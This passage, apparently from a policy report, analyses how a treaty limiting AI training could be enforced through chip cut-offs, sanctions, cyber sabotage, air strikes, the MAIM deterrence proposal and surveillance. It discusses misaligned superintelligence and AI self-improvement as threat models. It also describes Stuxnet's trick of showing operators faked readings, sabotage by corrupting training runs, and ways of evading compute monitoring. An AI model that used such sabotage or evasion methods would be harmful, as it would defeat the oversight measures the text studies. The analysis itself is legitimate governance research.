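Suppose instead that enforcers detect and stop 90% of such projects. The government will still try, because a 10% chance of winning 99 outweighs a 90% chance of losing 1. Enforcement can still protect everyone else by stopping most attempts, even though it doesn't deter them. But if the government can keep trying, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, so enforcers have to take away the means of trying again.

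How much leaders expect to gain by cheating depends on how dangerous they think the forbidden AI is. A leader who thinks the AI is as likely to kill everyone as to bring victory, and who gives both outcomes equal weight, would expect no gain from building it. Convincing governments of the danger might deter cheating more than any punishment would. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger to comply, and want the threat of force mainly for those who don't.

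### Cutting off chips

Enforcers can act fastest against a developer that rents its chips. A cloud company can end a customer's training run the same day, without sanctions or military force, if it knows who the customer is and what they are using the chips for.

Refusing to sell a developer more chips will slow its next project, but a developer that owns its chips can continue a run already under way unless the chips need licences that the authorities can let lapse.

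American export controls are the closest test of a longer cut-off. Three years after they began, Scher and colleagues guessed that the leading Chinese company was only about six months behind. That gap doesn't show how much the controls delayed the company, which might have been level or ahead without them, but they clearly didn't stop Chinese developers. The controls also gave buyers a reason to smuggle chips and China a reason to make its own, and both make chips harder for outsiders to count.

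### Sanctions work best before anyone cheats

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that economic sanctions work better than their reputation suggests. That reputation is poor because governments under sanctions often carry on regardless. Miller studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred governments from starting new ones.

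Both results have the same explanation. A government that depends on the United States for trade or protection sees the threat of sanctions and never starts. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated ones with little to lose, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposes usually fail, and a study of only those cases will miss the governments that the threat deterred.

According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also spread and rules on nuclear exports tightened in those years, but Miller attributes most of the decline to the threat of sanctions.

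The rule about existing programmes has exceptions. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that a credible threat can stop an existing nuclear programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan is a cautionary example. It promised in 1976 to give up sensitive nuclear work, later resumed some of it in secret, and stopped for good only in 1988, after one of its scientists defected and the United States intervened.

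This suggests that a treaty limiting training should specify the sanctions before anyone cheats. If the United States and China both backed the threat, it would put pressure on nearly every other country, because nearly all of them depend on at least one of the two. But the United States and China depend much less on each other, and they are the most likely to be able to build a dangerous AI.

Sanctions are also too slow to interrupt a training run. The UN Security Council first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran did not accept the main agreement limiting the programme until July 2015. A developer could finish more than thirty 90-day runs in a row in that time.

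### Sabotage by computer

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The centrifuges' control systems weren't connected to the internet, so the worm could travel on USB sticks. Once it found the right industrial controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while showing operators normal readings it had recorded earlier.

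Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those at the plant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. The delay could have been anywhere from almost nothing to two years.

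The worm also escaped from Natanz and infected tens of thousands of other computers. Security researchers found it that way in 2010, and after that Iran knew what to look for. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 cyberattack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, so the sabotage may have encouraged retaliation in kind.

Crashing the computers would do little to set back a training run, because developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model and can restart from the latest one. Quietly corrupting the calculations would do more harm. If the developer noticed after 30 days and had to return to a copy from before the attack, it would lose a month's work, plus the time it took to find the cause. An AI that is good at finding security holes could help plan such an attack, but the developer could use a similar AI to check its own systems.

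### Air strikes

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. These strikes had very different results.

| Target | Delay | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Disputed; Iraq was close to a bomb ten years later | Started a secret weapons programme using another method |
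| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Cleared the ruins and put up another building |
| Iran's enrichment plants, 2025 | About six months, by US intelligence estimates | Kept inspectors out and strengthened its tunnels |

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, often cited as a success by supporters of preventive strikes, had mixed effects. It forced Iraq to take a slower technical route to the bomb, but it also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* doubts that the strike delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor wasn't well suited to making plutonium. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) adds that Iraq concealed its new facilities to protect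 them from another attack. They stayed hidden until the Gulf War.

Israel's attack on Syria's reactor is the best evidence in favor of bombing. Syria had built the reactor with North Korean help and had no obvious way to replace it. Israel didn't publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. But civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody knows whether Syria would have tried again in peacetime.

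Officials disagreed about how much damage the strikes did to Iran's nuclear program. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report put the setback at "maybe a few months", while the director of national intelligence said Iran would need years to rebuild its three main sites. The Pentagon settled on one to two years, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon B-2 strikes set back Iran's nuclear program 1-2 years* (2025).

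Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* distinguishes how long Iran needs to rebuild its programme from how long it needs to make one weapon. Iran's enriched uranium may have survived, so it could make a weapon without rebuilding the whole programme.

Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. Two months of further war in 2026 didn't change the estimate, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets. The true delay may be longer, since Israel also killed several leading nuclear scientists.

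The strikes on Iran have made its remaining nuclear work harder to monitor. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

By August 2025, Iran was covering tunnel entrances near Natanz with concrete and soil, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* found more road activity at nearby Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. DW cites an estimate that parts of the site are 80 to 100 metres underground, and inspectors have never been inside. Iran began digging there years before the strikes, so the strikes don't explain the whole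 effort.

Bombing has not made Iran more willing to compromise either. American intelligence analysts concluded in July 2026 that its government was unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

A large data centre is a much easier target than a tunnel full of centrifuges, because it has to get rid of so much heat. Rebuilding one might take about twenty months, as long as Horinger took to build, and the owner would also have to replace the chips. But a saved copy of a half-trained model is far easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium, and if the owner has another set of chips ready, the strike may delay the model by only a few days. A 325-chip cluster in the basement of an office block would be a very poor target, because attackers would have to bomb the building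 to destroy it.

### Deterring a race with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose turning this kind of threat into a stable arrangement called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce a superintelligence, because a rival that had one might be able to overcome their nuclear weapons. If every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

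The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because they fear retaliation, but MAIM relies on attacking before a rival finishes its AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a bomb. They want governments to discuss in advance which actions they would not tolerate, and to start with milder sabotage before trying anything more violent. They hope this arrangement will hold for some years, until states can build one with better verification.

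Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI development has no clear red lines that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one such line is an *intelligence recursion*, their term for AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if they had better information.

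They also argue that vague red lines can deter. No country has destroyed the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a rival could easily misjudge the shift from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them, because it happens gradually and inside a company.

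In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't see each other's progress well enough and that a sudden advance might surprise them. Researchers at RAND, led by the political scientist Iskander Rehman, worry that a state with bad intelligence might attack too early and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say they come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but a government would still have to rely on poor evidence when deciding whether to bomb a data centre.

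The most damaging objection comes from Rehman and colleagues, who point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the deterrence condition, this means L is close to zero and p has to be close to one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that continuing despite warnings would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. Those disadvantages are real, but small compared with a prize that a government considers decisive. MAIM would therefore have to work mostly by stopping projects, but Stuxnet and the air strikes suggest that sabotage often just delays them.

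### What the draft agreement allows

The draft by Scher and colleagues adds rules and further penalties to the threat of sabotage. If one country suspects another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then call for a challenge inspection, and the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

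These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware or facilities. They apply to countries inside and outside the agreement, and come with several conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that somebody is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and normally follows milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
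- The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the action to take territory or change a government.
- The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a country that abused the rule.

Other members of the agreement promise not to treat a legitimate action as aggression. A country outside the agreement has made no such promise, and it may not accept the drafters' claim that self-defence covers attacks on AI projects. That claim would be difficult to defend legally, because the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

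The timetable is quick by diplomatic standards but may still be too slow. Ten thousand H100s can exceed the draft's training limit in three days, while the accused is still preparing its explanation. The draft lets members skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". But with training runs that short, nearly every serious case would be time-sensitive, so members could easily end up skipping those steps routinely.

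Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. But the draft lets any member take a Protective Action without the Council's prior approval. So in a dispute between the two strongest members, each would decide for itself whether the evidence justified an attack.

The draft also includes rules meant to stop a country from leaving and then racing, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb. A withdrawing country must give twelve months' notice and use that time to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. They mention stronger options, such as letting the United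 States and China install switches that could permanently shut down each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries.

### Is this still short of drastic force?

A system that can end in air strikes still relies on drastic force, and at best makes it rarer. Suppose that losing chips, sanctions and sabotage each persuaded or stopped half of the violators who got that far. One in eight would remain, and the enforcers would have to choose between bombing and giving up. Yudkowsky's premise that stopping unwilling developers takes great power still holds in those cases.

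Enforcement under the draft still differs from a pivotal act in important ways. A pivotal act such as burning every GPU would punish countries that had done nothing wrong, and no government could avoid it by complying. Under the draft, a government knows the rules beforehand, can answer an accusation, and can keep using existing AI if it obeys. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, also reviews every attack, and an attack is supposed to end once the forbidden project does. Most of these differences disappear if a single country invokes the emergency exception on secret evidence from its own AI.

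An aligned AI could help most by finding projects early. Governments might have a year to try inspections and sanctions if it discovered a hidden data centre during construction, but only days if it discovered the site halfway through a training run, and they would then be much more tempted to attack. The AI could also assemble evidence that other countries could check, so they wouldn't have to rely on the attacker's claims.

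A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China would be hard to believe and extremely dangerous to carry out, because both countries have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran when they were bombed. A more believable threat is that the other side will leave the agreement and resume training. That might deter a government that fears losing the race, but carrying it out would restart the race the limit was meant to prevent.

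## The surveillance that enforcement requires

Governments would rarely need to threaten anyone if they found forbidden projects early, but finding them early would require watching people who have done nothing wrong. The number of people watched depends mainly on how much compute a dangerous model takes. A project that needs 32,500 H100s will usually be in a large data centre, but one that needs three could be in a student's bedroom.

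### From chip factories to personal computers

| Where inspectors look | Who comes under watch | What triggers a closer look | Dangerous run that makes this necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | A handful of manufacturers and their suppliers | Output that doesn't match the chip register | Any size |
| Large data centres | Cloud companies, AI developers and their biggest customers | A detector's alarm, or a customer nearing the threshold | About 10²⁶ FLOP |
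| Small clusters | Universities, start-ups and anyone else with more than sixteen chips | An unregistered sale, or a tip | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| AI researchers and their code | Tens of thousands of specialists | Code that seems to contain a new training method | Any size, if the limit is to last |
| Personal computers | Almost everyone | Software that classifies someone's activity as forbidden | About 10²¹ FLOP |

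Watching chip factories affects the fewest people. Inspectors could also work with the companies that make chip-design software, so that only legitimate organisations can use it.

At large data centres, much of the information that enforcement requires already exists. Ansari notes that cloud companies record which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected, for billing. Under one proposal he describes, a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of the training threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a customer can split its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to pool their records. These records also don't cover chips that a developer keeps on its own premises.

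Small clusters are far more numerous. By the estimates in earlier sections, companies have made about 20 million AI chips, and about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres. If the other 1% of chips were kept sixteen to a room, they would occupy about 12,500 rooms, many of them in ordinary offices and universities.

A powerful gaming graphics card is about a sixth as fast as an H100. At 40% utilization, it performs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so personal computers matter only if dangerous training comes to require very little compute.

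*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. Each reduction would keep the limit effective, but smaller clusters could then break it, so inspectors would have to watch more people.

### Why chips are not enough

If training runs are limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, an algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute lets a developer legally train a model that would previously have taken 10²⁵ FLOP. Better training data can have a similar effect. A lasting limit therefore has to slow research as well as restrict chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would undermine verification, such as ways of spreading a training run over many small sites.

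In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, one of the draft's authors, lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance. Five aren't strictly verification mechanisms. One of these is having world leaders declare that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior ordered it. Scher leaves open which research to prohibit.

For organisations that governments already know about, Scher favours the automated code review described earlier. The review could also cover experiment logs and documents, and people would see only what the AI flags. Governments could also station auditors inside these organisations, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. More intrusive options include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, official review of papers before publication, and secure offices where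 phones aren't allowed.

Scher also wants inspectors to check training runs on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might invent a better algorithm with eight chips, but it would need many more to get the full benefit. If inspectors review every large run, the laboratory can't use the new method on declared chips without exposing itself, though it could still use the method at a hidden data centre.

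If the permitted AI models are capable of forbidden research, inspectors also have to make sure that nobody uses them for it. Scher suggests software that examines users' prompts and the models' answers, as many AI companies already do to detect other kinds of misuse. But this monitoring would extend the surveillance from tens of thousands of researchers to everyone who uses a chatbot. And because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could have high confidence only if the monitoring covered virtually all the relevant ones.

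According to Scher, whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees are straightforward to introduce. Whistleblower channels are also difficult to abuse, which makes them a good place to start.

Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If 30,000 people do such research today, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 would remain. He calls the estimate speculative and is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions. He worries most about secret data centres, because a project whose AI can do the research needs chips but hardly any human experts.

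### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or a mixture of good and bad, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce a black ball, which will probably devastate any civilisation that has not become much better at preventing dangerous acts. The easy nuclear bomb in Tyre's argument, made with metal and glass, is one of Bostrom's examples.

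If anyone could make such a weapon at home, the police would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. An AI screens the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or dispatch a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

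Bostrom argues that the danger is one reason to have the capacity for this system, but he leaves open whether it should be built overall. He also points out that the system would take years to build, while a new technology might give only days of warning. Governments might therefore want to build the system early and keep it on standby, which he admits would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

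An AI that anyone could train on a gaming computer might be a black ball of this kind, but a model that needs 32,500 chips is not, because a government can find most of the places where someone could train it. Bostrom also notes that watching citizens doesn't solve conflicts between states. Such surveillance might even help a government break a training treaty, since officials who can see every screen would probably notice an employee preparing to contact foreign inspectors.

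Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. If an AI monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would raise 8,000 false alarms a day, or almost three million a year. If 1,000 people in the world were training an unauthorized model, nearly every accusation would be false.

The people who run the surveillance might also abuse their access. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency reported twelve confirmed cases in the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance, sometimes to spy on partners or former partners. A government could do far more harm than these individual rule-breakers by changing the rules and using the system against its opponents.

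Surveillance powers tend to outlast the emergency that justified them. Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and set it to expire at the end of 2005, but then extended it repeatedly, and it lasted until 2020. With a training limit, officials will also always have a good argument for keeping the surveillance, because once an efficient algorithm makes dangerous training cheap, nobody can make people forget it.

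Restrictions on research could also suppress useful science. In the 1990s the American government regulated the export of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations relaxed the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials who review AI research would similarly have to decide what to restrict without knowing which ideas would prove valuable. Young researchers might avoid a whole subject if a harmless paper could lead to a criminal investigation.

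### How far the comparison with nuclear inspection holds

Supporters of a training limit have a good reply to concerns about mass surveillance as long as dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors would then concentrate on perhaps a few hundred large industrial sites that are already heavily guarded. The IAEA checks seals at nuclear power plants without requiring citizens to wear cameras, and most people never notice its inspections.

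People also compare compute monitoring with bank monitoring, which is a less reassuring precedent. Banks have to identify their customers, watch their transactions and report suspicious ones. American financial institutions file more than four million such reports a year. Similar checks on cloud customers could therefore grow to cover everyone who rents a chip.

The reply becomes much weaker at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster of 325 chips fits in an ordinary office. It fails once inspectors have to read researchers' unpublished work or users' conversations with chatbots, because they are then monitoring what people write and think about instead of an industrial process. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers both small clusters and research, so it already goes beyond inspecting a few hundred sites.

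### Seeing less

Engineers can reduce what inspectors see, but every method still reveals something.

| Method | What stays hidden | What inspectors still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Usage totals from cloud companies | Code, data and models | Who is renting a lot of compute, and when |
| Readings such as a chip's power draw | The model and its data | Whether the chip is probably training, and how busy the site is |
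| Hashes of network traffic | The traffic itself | How much data moves, and later the contents of any sample they check directly |
| An AI inspector that releases only a verdict | Everything the AI reads | The answer, and a little more with each new question |
| Automated code review | Code that the software clears | Code that the software flags, including innocent trade secrets |

Usage totals can be sensitive too. A competitor that knew a company had just tripled its compute could guess that a new model was coming.

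Deleting records quickly would protect people from later abuse, but it would also prevent a better AI from rechecking those records for violations that earlier software missed. A compromise is to keep the records encrypted and require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can open them. That should stop a corrupt official acting alone, but it won't help much if one government controls all the bodies.

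Even a system that protects secrets well can be repurposed. Harack expects companies to save money by using one verification system to show that they comply with many rules. But a system that can check for forbidden training code could also check for forbidden political opinions if somebody changed the question. Both sides should therefore have to approve every new question, and the public should be able to see the list of questions.

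### What the law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court extended its reach in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. After a Virginia credit union was robbed in 2019, police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres. They started with 19 devices, asked for more data on nine, and obtained the names of three users. As WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains, the Court ruled six to three that this was a search, even though Google held the data. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

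An AI that compares every large electricity customer with every known chip sale would also start with everyone and narrow the list. Electricity and purchase records probably remain easier to obtain, because the Court kept its older rulings that people lose some protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. But Justice Alito warned in dissent that the new reasoning might eventually protect even a person's Amazon purchases. WilmerHale thinks the reasoning is most likely to extend to material that users regard as their own, such as emails and documents stored online. Training code on a rented server could well qualify.

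Lu (2025) made a similar distinction in *Compute Monitoring* before the ruling. A cloud company can probably report how many chips a customer used without violating the customer's rights. Forcing the company to decrypt training data may be an unconstitutional search. Ordering it to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably also violate the First Amendment, because American courts treat some computer code as speech. The courts never settled that question in the best-known dispute, in 2016, because the FBI found another way into the iPhone it wanted Apple to unlock.

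Lu's analysis also raises a problem for automated review. If a company chooses to scan its customers' files, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't apply, but it may if the government orders the scan. American appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at. Two have required one, and two have not. This disagreement would affect Scher's plan, in which software reads everything and people see only what it flags.

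Physical inspections have clearer rules. Under the U.S. Code, a site's owner may refuse entry to IAEA inspectors for any reason. The government can then ask a judge for a warrant, which requires either specific evidence of a violation or a neutral plan for choosing sites. A similar law should allow random visits to registered data centres. But the nuclear law generally excludes research data from inspections, and inspectors would need that data to enforce restrictions on AI research. Its civil penalty for obstruction is at most $25,000 a day, so refusing entry throughout a 90-day training run would cost at most $2.25 million, less than a quarter of the price of 325 H100s.

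The rules for chemical weapons are stricter about challenge inspections. If an owner refuses one, U.S. law (*22 USC 6725*) requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A detector alarm with a 6% chance of being right would be unlikely to persuade a judge. Officials would also need the warrant quickly, because the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the host country only 24 hours to admit inspectors. In *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, Hersey and Ventura (1998) predicted that officials would probably fail to meet the constitutional requirements for these warrants. They were writing about an early version of the law, and their prediction is untested because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

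Congress could try to treat large data centres as a "closely regulated" industry, which officials may sometimes inspect without a warrant. That might be difficult, since by 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. The Trump administration's March 2026 recommendations for AI legislation give no guidance on searches, and The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out that they never mention the Fourth Amendment.

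European law gives regulators more access in some respects. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, if necessary by examining their source code. These powers are useful against developers the Commission knows about, but much less useful against a hidden cluster.

EU competition law offers a model for searching buildings. The European Commission can order a search of a company's offices without a judge's warrant, but it needs a court's approval to search a private home. In 2015, in a case brought by the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the EU's highest court accepted such office searches because companies can challenge them afterwards. But it ruled two later searches of Deutsche Bahn unlawful because officials had told the inspectors about a separate suspicion before the first search began. An AI inspector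 that looked for training violations and also reported tax fraud would probably face the same objection.

The main legal obstacle for foreign inspectors in China is getting the government's permission. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty could provide that approval in advance. Beijing can easily order a Chinese company to admit inspectors, but an American judge might refuse a warrant for the equivalent search. The Chinese government could then mistake an ordinary court decision for an American attempt to cheat, so the treaty should specify what happens when a court blocks an inspection.

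### The case for resilience

Some critics think governments should put most of their effort into *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, rather than *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that watching data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so keeping the restrictions effective would require "increasingly draconian measures".

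They also worry about depending on a single barrier. If someone steals a restricted model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on keeping AI scarce will have few other defences. Restricting AI to a few companies would also mean that only their employees had the access that some safety research requires.

Resilience has worked reasonably well in computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years, programs have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can. Governments left these programs freely available, and defenders used them to repair their systems. To guard against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not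 an attacker used AI.

They say nonproliferation can achieve a delay of at most a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up with the best ones. This is a strong objection to restricting only a few American companies. It is weaker against a treaty that stops every major developer, since the developers of downloadable models would have to stop too. But their warning that training will get cheaper also applies to a treaty.

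The deeper disagreement is about the worst case. If a misaligned superintelligence destroyed civilisation, nobody could restore it the way a hospital restores its computers after an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of such a disaster, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. They concede that nonproliferation might be necessary if superintelligence is coming.

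Governments can protect whistleblowers, require developers to report serious incidents and build early-warning systems without settling this argument, and all three measures would also help enforce a training limit. The conflict is over measures such as releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour such releases because they spread power and help defenders, but admit that the releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that later decided to impose a limit could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

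## Forecasts and models: how many years enforcement could hold

A fixed training limit gets weaker every year, because better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, governments have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²² FLOP within a little over four years to keep the same protection, and three H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in 90 days.

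How long enforcement could hold therefore depends heavily on the rate of this progress. Published estimates range from 3 times a year, which would cut the compute needed to a third each year, to 60 times a year.

### Three times a year, or sixty

Nearly all the estimates come from comparing models that already exist. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews them, describes two methods. The first is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute over time, and draw a line through them. The second is to use data on many AI models to fit a statistical model of how ability depends on compute and date.

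In 2024, Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, counting only gains from *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models on a common scale of ability and includes some of the gains from later stages. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also includes later stages and draws trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025. The lines were steeper for some levels of ability than for others, so the result depended on the averaging method.

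| Estimate | Method | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mainly a statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Same paper | Direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Lines, median slope | 16 | – |
| Same post | Lines, average weighted by the author's judgement | 60 | – |

The higher figures come from more recent models, so progress may have sped up, perhaps because companies now put much more effort into the later stages of training. But the line-drawing method relies on few models and can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

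The statistical method can rely on the false assumption that all companies have equally good software at any given date. One critic argued that this could distort the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Companies also tune their models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that the rate is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times.

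MIRI measures how quickly developers can match an ability that someone has already reached. This is the right thing to measure for later developers, because they are following someone else.

### Progress that needs scale

Small developers may benefit less from better algorithms than big ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various algorithmic improvements to see how much compute each saved. Earlier research had put the total saving between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but they could account for less than 100-fold at small scale, even after adding savings that other researchers had reported.

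Most of the rest seems to come from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's leading language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. In the experiments, it rose from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

If future inventions work the same way, a hidden cluster will gain less from them than a company training at 10²⁷ FLOP would. A cap on the size of training runs would also stop the progress that comes from making them larger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a strong version of this, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

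The evidence for this is thin, though. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments no larger than about 10¹⁸. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large share of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

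A developer can get better data through *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If distillation worked as well for dangerous abilities, a later developer with access to the enforcers' aligned AI could gain about three years of progress at once, assuming a slow rate of threefold a year. Governments would therefore have to monitor who queries their best model and how much.

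### When sixteen chips become enough

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. A cluster of sixteen H100s, the largest that can go unregistered under the draft by Scher and colleagues, performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, or 1/5,000 of that amount. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cluster could train the model in a year once ln 5,000 ÷ ln *r* years have passed. A single gaming card performs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, so it falls short by a factor of 500,000.

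| Progress per year | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times, if research restrictions work well | 21 | 32 |
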